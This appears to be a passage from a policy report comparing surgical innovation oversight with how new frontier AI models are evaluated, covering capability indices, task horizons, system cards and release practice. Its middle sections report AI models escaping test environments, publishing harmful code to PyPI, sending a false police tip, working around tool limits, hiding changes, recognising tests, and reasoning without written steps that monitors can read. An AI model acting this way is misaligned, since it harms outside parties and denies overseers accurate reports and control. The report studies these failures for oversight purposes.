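The surgeon knows best what she plans to do, but she may also gain the most from doing it. The Royal College guide lists payments from device makers, fees for the operation, and a reputation that brings in patients asking for the new technique. Even a surgeon with no money at stake may be too optimistic about her own idea. The guide describes a breast surgeon in England who devised a "cleavage-sparing mastectomy" and performed it without proper oversight, harming many patients. A checklist that he filled in himself would have done little to protect them, since he could have called the operation routine after the first few cases.

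The Macquarie team has considered asking the whole operating team to use the tool. If two people fill it in independently, each with 90% accuracy, and the hospital acts when either flags an operation, it will miss 0.2 of the 20 radically new operations on average, but will have about 206 flags to deal with instead of 116. If it acts on an operation only when both flag it, it will have 26 flags but miss about four of the 20.

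Those figures depend on the two people judging independently. Birchley and colleagues warn that a surgeon's rank may silence the rest of the team, and a nurse who copies the surgeon's answers adds no second judgment. The two should therefore send their forms separately to somebody outside the team, as in the plan for the Australian trial.

Some of the questions need no judgment. A hospital clerk with good records could check whether the hospital and the surgeon have used a device before. The surgeon would still have to describe the planned operation and explain any change, but colleagues with no stake in it could decide whether it needs a full review. The Royal College's guide recommends that hospitals set up innovation committees where possible, with surgeons who understand the technique and people who can represent patients. The only surgeons who understand a very specialized operation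 may be the inventor's friends or rivals, and the guide suggests regional or national oversight when a hospital lacks the expertise.

A form completed before an operation cannot include unplanned changes the surgeon makes during it. Some of these changes respond to emergencies that will never recur, but others work well enough that the surgeon wants to repeat them. A hospital could ask her to report any unplanned change afterward and to fill in the checklist before she makes the same change again.

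## How far new AI models depart from earlier ones

It is less obvious what the intervention is with a frontier AI model (a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability yet reached) than with surgery, where a hospital committee at least knows that it is reviewing an operation.

### The model or the product

On November 9, 2026, the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), both use the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Organizations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

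Fable and Mythos, which Anthropic released on the same day, count as one new intervention if the intervention is just the trained model, but as two if it also includes the model's safeguards, tools and users. Their risks may differ. For example, a request for help breaking into a computer network might fail with Fable and succeed with Mythos.

Safeguards can also change while the model stays the same. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page, an update to the biology safeguards of the older Fable 5 substantially reduced false alarms. A single product can also contain two models. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, found that Fable 5 fell back to an older model, Opus 4.8, on 2% of tasks in one test.

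The amount of computing power a model can use on a task also matters, much as the dose of a drug does. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving itself) quotes Peter Wildeford's rough figure that AI companies run their models with 10,000 times as much computing power as the public does. The companies can therefore get much more out of the same model.

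The right unit of comparison depends on what someone wants to predict. Testers should compare trained models with the safeguards off to find out what a model could do if its safeguards failed, and compare whole products to predict the harm users are likely to face. Giving an old model access to a company's email may be a larger departure than replacing it with a slightly better model that can only chat.

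### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Developers usually measure progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Each benchmark is useful only for a while, because early models get almost everything wrong and later ones get almost everything right. The research group Epoch AI deals with this by combining 41 benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

The method comes from educational testing, where examiners sometimes need to compare students who took different exams. Epoch AI estimates a capability C for each model and a difficulty D for each benchmark. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

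score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The number *a* sets how steep the curve is. A computer fits the values to all the known results together, so no model has to take every test as long as enough of them overlap. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixed them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) a score of 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) a score of 150.

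Epoch AI points out that where a curve is steep, a small rise in the index goes with a large rise in the benchmark score. Three invented benchmarks show how much this matters for a model that improves from 169 to 174:

| Benchmark | Score at 169 | Score at 174 |
|---|---|---|
| Steep (D = 171.5, a = 0.5) | 22% | 78% |
| Shallow (D = 171.5, a = 0.1) | 44% | 56% |
| Easy (D = 150, a = 0.2) | 98% | 99% |

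### From 169 to 174

Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11, 2026 gave Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, five points above the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI estimated that the best score had been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, five points equal a little over four months of progress.

GPT-6 Astra does not appear in the data that Epoch AI downloaded on September 1, so it probably came out no more than ten weeks before Fable 5.2. At the trend rate, ten weeks would have added fewer than three points. But a single gap between records is a poor measure of pace, because records come at irregular intervals. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat the previous record by 2.4 points after 16 days, and two months later o3-pro added less than half a point.

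The trend line itself is a better comparison for Fable 5.2. Extended to November 9, it reaches about 168, with a 90% prediction interval of about 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 is at the top of that range, and if the trend held, a new record would score that high about one time in 20. It is six points above the line, while none of the 13 record models used to fit the line was more than about two points away. Fable 5.2 is therefore a capability jump, meaning a rise larger than the earlier trend predicted, though it only just qualifies given the uncertainty. A week later, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it, which makes a lucky result a less likely explanation.

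The scores are uncertain by about three points in either direction, and they change when Epoch AI adds data. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores 154.0 in one Epoch AI dataset and 153.1 in another.

The change is easier to see over a longer period. The index rose 24 points in the 29 months from GPT-4, in March 2023, to GPT-5, and another 24 in the 15 months from GPT-5 to Fable 5.2. A developer who compared each model only with the one before could miss the cumulative change, as reviewers did with long chains of medical devices.

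Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects to all such comparisons. One degree Celsius is always the same amount of warming, but nobody has shown that one point on a capability index is always the same amount of improvement. The step from 169 to 174 could be far larger or far smaller than the step from 130 to 135. He is right, and the objection also applies to any claim that progress has doubled. The index can show that Fable 5.2 came earlier than the trend predicted, but not how far the model is from its predecessors in any ability that matters for safety.

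A new model's similarity to its predecessor is also reassuring only if somebody has validated the predecessor. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic had at first thought its Mythos model so disruptive that no existing safeguards were sufficient. Less than three months later, in June 2026, Anthropic released a public version, Fable 5, which was only five months old when Fable 5.2 came out.

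### The length of tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a more concrete unit, the time a task takes a skilled professional. It times professionals on software tasks, then gives the same tasks to AI agents, which are models that can use tools and act over many steps. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent should succeed half the time. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. This figure measures how hard the tasks were, not how long GPT-5 worked on them, as agents are usually several times faster than people.

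METR (2026) found that in its original data, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, starting from GPT-5, the horizon would reach 16 hours in spring 2027. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The best models had apparently reached 16 hours about a year ahead of the old trend. Until METR has enough longer tasks, it cannot show how far later models have moved beyond these models.

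The data on the longest tasks were weak even before that. METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. METR (2026) later calculated that errors in task lengths might inflate the best models' horizons, and that correcting the errors could lower those horizons by about 30%, though anything from 0% to 60% was possible. A 30% reduction would equal less than four months of progress at the old trend's rate.

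The tasks are also tidier than most real work. They have clear instructions, and a computer can score them. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

### Acceleration at Anthropic

METR also studied the pace of progress at Anthropic, where its staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main finding. Scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

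The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and was 1.4 when METR included models from other companies, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR suggested that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

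Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could be explained by a single step up with the Mythos models and an otherwise unchanged pace, but he thinks the scores of unreleased models rule that out. After a single step, testers could study the new level once and then use what they learned to predict later models. If the pace has doubled, each model's record goes out of date twice as fast.

METR's starting date also affects the result. Epoch AI had already found that progress on its index sped up by 90% around April 2024, so METR's baseline was already a fast period. Multiplying the two figures gives a pace more than three times that of 2022 and 2023, but one figure covers the whole industry and the other a single company. Epoch AI also assumes one sudden change of pace, but concedes that real accelerations may be more gradual.

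### The dispute over emergent abilities

A trend in overall capability does not show when a particular ability will appear. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On some arithmetic tests, for example, models did no better than chance up to a certain size and then improved quickly.

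Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that much of the suddenness came from the scoring. If a test counts a ten-digit answer as correct only when every digit is right, steady improvement on each digit can produce a sharp rise in the score. A model that gets each digit right 80% of the time, independently, will get 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, of the answers right. At 90% per digit it will get 35%, and at 98% it will get 82%.

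All-or-nothing scoring is a good explanation for many of the apparent jumps in ability between AI models, but this is less reassuring than it sounds. If an attack on a power company takes ten steps and fails when any one of them goes wrong, all-or-nothing scoring is the realistic measure. Steady improvement on each step would then take the attacker from almost certain failure to probable success. With a measure that gives partial credit, people may see this coming, provided that somebody has measured the right steps.

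Later work suggests that this is hard for single tasks. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho found that scores on particular tasks followed a simple, predictable trend in only 39% of the cases they examined. Overall capability is easier to forecast. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the Epoch index, uses the combined scores to make simple forecasts and detect sudden accelerations. The trend line fitted to the index also stayed close to the actual scores for almost two years before Fable 5.2.

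### What an average can hide

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports scores on the hardest tier of below 10% for Anthropic's Opus 4.5, about 75% for GPT-5.5 and 88% for Fable 5. Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025 and Fable 5 in June 2026, so Anthropic's models went from failing nearly all of these problems to solving most of them in under seven months. Over the same period, they gained about 12 points on the Epoch index, which is less than the trend adds in a year.

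A single steep S-shaped curve passes close to all three scores, so progress may have been continuous. An analyst who had known the curve's shape in advance could have predicted roughly how Fable 5 would perform.

Reasoning without written steps is a more troubling case. Models usually work through a hard problem in text, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. Using data up to April 2026, researchers had forecast that models working without a CoT would reach a time horizon of about seven minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that GPT-6 Astra has already reached roughly 15 to 40 minutes. The figure is rough because the model scored close to the test's maximum, but the UK's AI Security Institute also estimated 30 minutes, using only mathematics problems.

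These forecasters tracked the right ability but were still wrong by about three years. GPT-6 Astra's overall score of 169 was only a few months ahead of the trend, and the model improved modestly in other areas. OpenAI reports that it scored 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, compared with 65.7% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, though it also needed much less time per task.

The ability that jumped matters for safety. Developers read a model's written reasoning partly to catch it planning something it shouldn't. The more a model can work out without writing anything down, the less they will catch this way.

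Smooth average progress can hide a sharp change in one dangerous ability, and it probably sometimes does. If a model's score on one of 41 benchmarks rises from 10% to 90% while the others stay the same, the plain average rises by about two percentage points. A change confined to one benchmark can be similarly hard to see in the Epoch index, although the index is not a plain average. If none of the benchmarks tests the dangerous ability, the index may not change at all.

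### The case for an old mechanism

Most frontier models are transformers, a type of neural network that dates from 2017. Developers first train these models to predict text, then train them further by rewarding good answers. Seen that way, Fable 5.2 has the same mechanism as its predecessors, so their record should be a good guide to its behavior.

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from 2024. Before that autumn, the best score on the Epoch index was rising by six points a year. In September OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first "reasoning" models, trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems at length before answering. In the September 2026 version of the index, o1-mini is 6.6 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the previous best, a gain that would have taken more than a year at the old rate but took 12 weeks. Afterward the best score rose more than twice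 as fast as before. Fable 5.2's four months of progress looks modest by comparison.

Reasoning models used the same transformer architecture as earlier models, but the way they reached an answer had changed a lot. Whether their mechanism was new therefore depends on how much detail one uses to describe it, as it did with the antibody TGN1412.

A model with a new architecture can also be unimpressive. In November 2026, Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Mini, a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly. It scored only 20 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. A rule triggered only by new architecture would cover this small model but not Fable 5.2.

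For TGN1412, the useful method was to start from the developer's prediction and check each step it relied on. The same method works for AI models:

| Prediction about the new model | What it relies on | Support from earlier models |
|---|---|---|
| It will handle routine coding questions well | Similar training and similar use | Strong |
| Its written reasoning will reveal a harmful plan | It has to write the plan down | Weaker since GPT-6 Astra |
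| A person will catch its mistakes | The work is short enough to check | Weak for tasks that would take a person days |

The same model can have a familiar mechanism for one purpose and an unfamiliar one for another. Any list of these mechanisms is less complete than it would be for a drug, because researchers cannot yet trace most of the steps by which a large model produces its answers.

The way companies make models has also changed. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what that implies for researchers' output. Progress comes partly from computing power and partly from better methods, so if AI doubles the overall rate of progress by improving methods, those methods must improve two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods also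 takes computing power for experiments, so researchers would have to get four to nine times as much done, rising to perhaps ten times as the easy ideas run out. Cotra calls this very uncertain, but Anthropic's staff informally reported a speedup of about twelve times.

Using AI to help develop models changes how they are made rather than how they work. It can still affect safety, as a production fault did with Cutter's polio vaccine. People who do ten times as much work may check each change less carefully, although they can also use AI for the checking.

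### Long tasks, teams and famous problems

Three of the abilities that models showed in 2026 had no validated predecessor, and each is new in a different way.

The ability of new AI models to work autonomously for long periods is mostly an extension of what earlier models could do. Suppose a job takes 100 steps and a single uncorrected error ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish fewer than 1% of such jobs. At 99% it will finish 37%, and at 99.9% it will finish 90%. Small gains in reliability are therefore enough to turn an assistant that needs constant supervision into one that can work alone for days. However, this way of using the models is new. A chatbot's safety record comes from conversations in which a person read every answer before acting on it, so it is weak evidence about the safety of an agent that acts hundreds of times between checks.

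Teams of agents combine models in a new way. In September 2026, dozens of agents directed by one Anthropic researcher wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 later formalized the proof in 30 hours. Each agent may be a familiar model, but one agent's mistake can become another's instructions, which tests of single agents cannot reveal. In this respect, a team resembles Marik's sepsis mixture, whose ingredients could interact, more than the Nash family's sequence of separate procedures.

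Solving famous open problems is the clearest case of a new ability. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof contains a completely new construction. No earlier model had done anything comparable, so no track record could have shown that this one would. But no public evidence suggests that the model works by a different mechanism from its predecessors, and years of rising mathematics scores had suggested that models were moving toward this ability.

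A new ability also poses less risk in mathematics than in some other fields. OpenAI's proof came with a version that a computer program can check line by line, so nobody has to trust the model. If a model used the same inventiveness to design a virus or a way into a bank's network, nobody could check the result this way beforehand. A committee would learn more from testing for those abilities directly than from asking whether the model is new.

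## What is unknown about the risks of new AI models, and whom they reach

Developers test frontier models directly for dangerous abilities and publish the results in a system card, a document released with each new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September 2026, is more than 200 pages long but leaves much about the model's risks unknown.

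### What the tests cover

The tests cover seven areas, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and alignment (whether the model acts as its developer intends). Anthropic ran most of them itself and let outside groups test some versions. It usually tested the finished model, but for several biology tests it used an earlier version without safeguards, because a model that refuses to answer looks less capable than it is.

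Anthropic uses biology test scores to help judge a model's risk against two thresholds. A model crosses the first if it could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and the second if it could replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new one. The new model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, and Anthropic counts anything above 0.80 as notable. As a precaution, it treats the first threshold as crossed.

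The judgment about the second threshold relied more on opinion. Experts tried to get dangerous help from the model and rated its answers on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. Anthropic concluded, "with some uncertainty", that the model does not reach the second threshold.

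Results like these can show that a model is able to give useful help, but they can't rule it out. When an expert gets none, somebody who asks better questions might still get some, and some of Anthropic's own testers found that they needed their expertise to frame good questions. A test also stops being informative once models do very well on it. On a test of running influence campaigns, a copy of the model without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because scores appeared to have reached the test's ceiling and the targets were simulated people.

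The tests of Mythos 5.2 two months later had similar limits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the system card on an exercise in which teams of scientists wrote research plans with the model's help. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same plans without it. The equivalent estimate for plans written with the earlier Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. No plan has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model probably did not cross the second threshold, but he wants to know what score would have crossed it, and he doubts that this method would catch a sudden change in advance. The first complaint is serious because researchers in a formal study define the outcome beforehand, so that they cannot decide after seeing the results that a high number is still not high enough.

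### What the tests missed

When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, it reported that an automated assessment had found a low level of misconduct, similar to Opus 4.8's. On July 30 it disclosed that Mythos 5 and two other models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic had searched the records of 141,006 test runs after OpenAI revealed that its own models had left a test environment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face.

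In Anthropic's tests, a model had to find a hidden piece of data on a practice network. The model was told it had no internet access, but a setup error had left it connected. In the worst case, Mythos 5 published a package of harmful code on PyPI, the site where programmers get most of their Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. Anthropic acknowledges that its audits before release gave no warning of misconduct this severe. The company had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

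The three incidents disclosed in July took place in six runs, or about one in 23,500 of those searched. At that rate, a test of 100 runs would have had less than a 0.5% chance of including even one such run. But the rate depends heavily on the setting. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a similar exercise with the safeguards off and internet access deliberately on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, about one in five, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations. The two rates cover different mixtures of models and tasks, so they don't measure a change over time. They do show that a rate measured under one set of conditions can be far too low to serve as an upper limit under another.

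Anthropic also changed its mind about what the incidents meant, which shows that a company can have complete records of an event and still misjudge what kind of harm it points to. In July it called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. Six weeks later, after rerunning parts of the records with altered evidence, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased toward finishing the task, and that Mythos 5 had disregarded strong signs that the systems were real.

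### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes less severe behavior. Claude models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data behind a fee or an access token, and worked around limits in one of their own web tools. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies in the United States. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal real-world impact.

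One of them involved an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages when it came to a page about the case with a form for tips. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) recounts that the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. The page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out forms.

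The model sent the tip on July 18. The website's system marked it as spam, and nobody forwarded it to investigators. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". They heard about the tip 81 days after the model sent it.

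The case did little damage, but it is good evidence that the risk profile is incomplete. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Haiku 4.5 had a perfect score on an earlier test of misconduct. A model can pass a test for blackmail and still send a false report to the police, because the test's designers were thinking of blackmail. The list of forbidden actions had the same weakness. A spam filter that Anthropic had nothing to do with kept the tip from reaching detectives.

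### Right once or right every time

Ordinary mistakes are easier to count than misconduct because they are more common, but the usual way of counting them is misleading. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for most people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, their average fell to 85.8%.

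All five could solve every family when given several attempts, so they had the ability but didn't use it reliably. Small error rates add up quickly. A model that is right 97% of the time, independently on each try, will get four answers in a row right 89% of the time and 20 in a row only 54% of the time. A tester who asks each question once will record the 97% and miss the lower rates that affect a company running the model all day.

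The exam is harder than a random selection of easy questions because Kelly and colleagues started each family from a question that at least one of five models available in spring 2026 had got wrong. About 73% of the wrong answers came from questions about what is in a picture, so users can partly predict where to be careful. The exam covers only single answers, and an agent that works for hours has many more chances to go wrong.

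### Evidence that the risks are limited

There is also evidence that newer models are less likely to act harmfully. Anthropic ran several models through a simulation of the situation behind the PyPI incident. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Even the 30% rate may overstate the danger, because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

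The company also widened its search from 141,006 records to about 481 million. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, then had Claude read the 9.2 million records that this scan flagged. It found no further case as bad as the four already known. When the company's own staff used Mythos 5.1, monitors detected the model working around safety restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs they checked. That rate is low, but it could still mean nearly 100 cases per million outputs.

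Anthropic also corrected some faults quickly. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published a month after the July disclosure, describes a new system that monitors for attempts by a model to leave its test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. After the false police tip, the company turned off live internet access in all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring works. A developer can also withdraw a hosted model. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* reports that access to both models stopped on June 12, three days after their release, because of a US export-control directive. DePuy could not have recalled its hip implants that quickly. But a developer cannot recall copies of a model that people have downloaded.

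The last piece of evidence is experience with earlier models, which Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives as one of four reasons to think that its models do not have a severe, general flaw that nobody has noticed. The strength of this argument depends on what counts as a case. Millions of conversations with one model provide a lot of evidence about that model, but for a prediction about the next one, the sample size is the number of models, just as it was the number of batches when the worry was a contaminated drug. If four successive models had been free of a flaw, the usual 95% bound would still allow up to a 53% chance of it in the fifth. That bound is too pessimistic because models in one family resemble each other, but resemblance did not help with Mythos 5, which Anthropic itself describes as an outlier.

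The Risk Report names other limits, including that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Models also increasingly identify situations as possible tests, so their behavior in tests is weaker evidence of how they will behave in use.

On balance, newer models behave better on the tests that the incidents inspired, but developers are less sure than before that such tests cover the right things. Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low" instead of "very low", and attributes this to greater uncertainty after the incidents, not to worse models. Models can also improve on old tests while failing in new ways. Anthropic's alignment researchers report substantial progress on the blackmail tests, but also describe models that altered records or hid a change to a program.

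### How many people, and how soon

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, and Google reported more than 650 million monthly users of its Gemini app. The numbers have probably grown since. They are counts of each product's users, who may be using different models, and they exclude people who encounter a model in another company's software.

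New models reach many of these people at once. Under the IDEAL framework, a new operation reaches more patients only in stages. A developer can offer a new model to all its customers on the day of release and replace it a few weeks later. The dates for Anthropic's most capable models in 2026 show the pace, starting with Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview:

| Model | Date | Days since the previous one |
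|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April 7 | – |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 9 | 63 |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 1 | 84 |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | November 9 | 69 |

If every problem took 81 days to discover, as the false tip did, two of these three models would have had a successor before anyone knew what was wrong with them. The January incident took about seven months to discover. A late discovery is still useful because later models may share the fault, but by then many people will have moved to a version with a shorter record.

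### Shared errors

A thousand doctors who rely on their own knowledge will mostly make different mistakes. If they all consult one model, they can all get the same wrong answer, because every copy has the same weights, the numbers it learned in training. The average doctor may make fewer mistakes than before, but many doctors will make the same ones.

How widely an error is shared depends on its type. The inconsistency that Kelly and colleagues measured is the less worrying type, because a user who asks again will often get a different answer and realize that something is wrong. If the model gives the same wrong answer every time, asking again only adds false confidence, and so does asking a second copy. A different company's model is a better check, as long as it did not learn the same error from the same texts.

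Safeguards can also fail for everyone at once. Anthropic uses automatic filters to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these filters were not running on conversations with the company's contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. One oversight left 133 million conversations unprotected over eleven months. Sharing a safeguard also has an advantage, because one repair restores the protection everywhere.

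### People who never use the model

The owners of the 15 systems that installed Mythos 5's package had not agreed to take part in a test of Claude, and neither had the Philadelphia police or the family of the murder victim. A count of users would not include any of them. Such a count becomes a poorer measure of exposure as a model acts more on websites and networks instead of just answering questions.

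Other people are harmed when somebody misuses a model. Anthropic (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in which attackers used Claude, and argues that the main danger is broader than writing new attack software. AI lets attackers work faster, against more targets and with fewer resources. The cases involved the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. It is mildly encouraging that none involved the more capable Fable or Mythos, although Fable had been publicly available for less than three months when the period ended.

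A user can read a warning and accept the risk of a wrong answer, but the target of an attack gets no warning and no choice. Earl reasons that patients can accept a risk only for themselves. By the same reasoning, the risk to people other than users strengthens the case for studying a model before release, and users' consent is a poor defense for skipping that study.

### Restricted release

One response is to let fewer people use the most dangerous abilities while evidence accumulates. In June, Anthropic offered Mythos 5 to a small group and planned to widen access later. By September, vetted life scientists could apply for Mythos 5.1 with looser biology safeguards, and Anthropic planned a similar program for cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes both programs as recently expanded. This approach resembles the staged introduction of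 a new operation more closely than a release to everyone would.

The scheme, though, restricts a set of abilities. The public gets the same model on the same day, under the name Fable and behind stronger filters. If the model has a fault that the filters do not cover, such as a tendency to invent facts under pressure, limiting access to Mythos protects nobody from it. The filters do cover some faults as well as misuse. Anthropic found that Fable 5's cybersecurity filters would have blocked all three incidents it disclosed in July, which occurred in tests without those filters.

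Evidence from a restricted group is also hard to extend to the public. Vetted security researchers have jobs and reputations to lose, so a year without misuse among them would be weak evidence of what criminals would do with the same access. Their use would provide better evidence about accidents, which can happen to careful users too, provided that Anthropic kept one version in use long enough to build up a record. Restriction may also deny the staff who protect a small hospital's network the help that a large security company gets.

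Restricting access is still worthwhile because it gives a developer more time before a wider release. The developer can widen access later, but can't undo what people have already done with an openly released model. Whether the extra time is useful depends on what the developer measures during it and what results would lead it to wait longer.

### Is mass use the study?

OpenAI has long argued for "iterative deployment", which means releasing stronger models step by step so that society can adapt and developers can learn from real use. A stronger version of this argument is that mass use is itself a study, and a better one than any laboratory could run. Van de Poel also views new technologies as social experiments, but he sets conditions on how they are monitored, contained and stopped.

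The argument is right that public use can reveal rare mistakes that testing would probably miss. Suppose agents carry out 10 million tasks a day and one in a million ends in a serious, visible mistake. A test of 10,000 tasks before release has about a 1% chance of including one. Public use will produce about ten a day, and even if people recognize and report only one in 100, the developer will hear of one about every ten days. Users also try things that no tester would think of.

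But a formal study needs more than the records that use produces. Somebody has to decide in advance which outcomes to look for, whom to compare the users with, and what result would stop the release. The false tip was in the police website's files from July 18, but nobody learned anything from it until October. Developers could add much of what is missing by giving a new model to a random tenth of their users first, publishing the outcomes they will track, and letting outsiders examine the results, much as Anthropic gave METR access to investigate its incidents. These additions would make the release a study rather than mostly a way of finding out what people complain about.

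The kind of harm matters even more than the design:

| Harm | Invented example | What mass use can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent, visible and reversible | Wrong opening hours for a shop | Nearly everything, within days |
| Rare but visible | An agent deletes a customer's files | A good deal, if people report it |
| Common but hidden | Code with a subtle security flaw | Little, unless somebody audits samples |
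| Delayed | Trainee lawyers who never learn to check a contract | Little for years, and then only by comparison with people who did not use the model |
| Catastrophic | A failure that shuts down several hospitals at once | Nothing until it happens |

For the last row, having more users does not lower the bound on catastrophes per year. Suppose a model has been in use for 69 days without a catastrophe. By the rule of three, that record is compatible with up to three catastrophes every 69 days, or about 16 a year, whether the model has a million users or a billion. A billion users carry out more tasks, which lowers the bound on the risk per task, but they will also carry out more tasks next year, and the two effects cancel. If use doubles after those 69 days, the yearly bound doubles too.

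Nobody expects an AI model to cause 16 catastrophes a year. That confidence has to rest on the tests, the safeguards and what researchers know about the model, because 69 days without a catastrophe are not enough to justify it.

Smaller incidents precede some catastrophes, so using a model can reveal something about harms it has not yet caused. An agent that ignores signs that it is attacking a real company has shown a tendency that could do far more damage elsewhere, and a developer that investigates such cases can act before that damage occurs. This works only if the smaller incidents come first and somebody recognizes them as warnings. No one had a milder reaction to TGN1412 before all six volunteers were in intensive care.

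## Rules for when a changed AI model must be tested afresh

In 2026 Anthropic replaced its most capable model about every ten weeks, so it had little time to learn from one version before releasing the next. Governments and AI companies have tried to decide in advance which new models need fresh tests. Most of the laws rely on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The companies rely more on their own judgment of how capable the model is.

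### Europe's compute threshold

The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the risk that the most capable models could cause widespread harm to public health, safety or society as a whole. Article 51 presumes that a model has such risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. It must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, which can be before the model exists.

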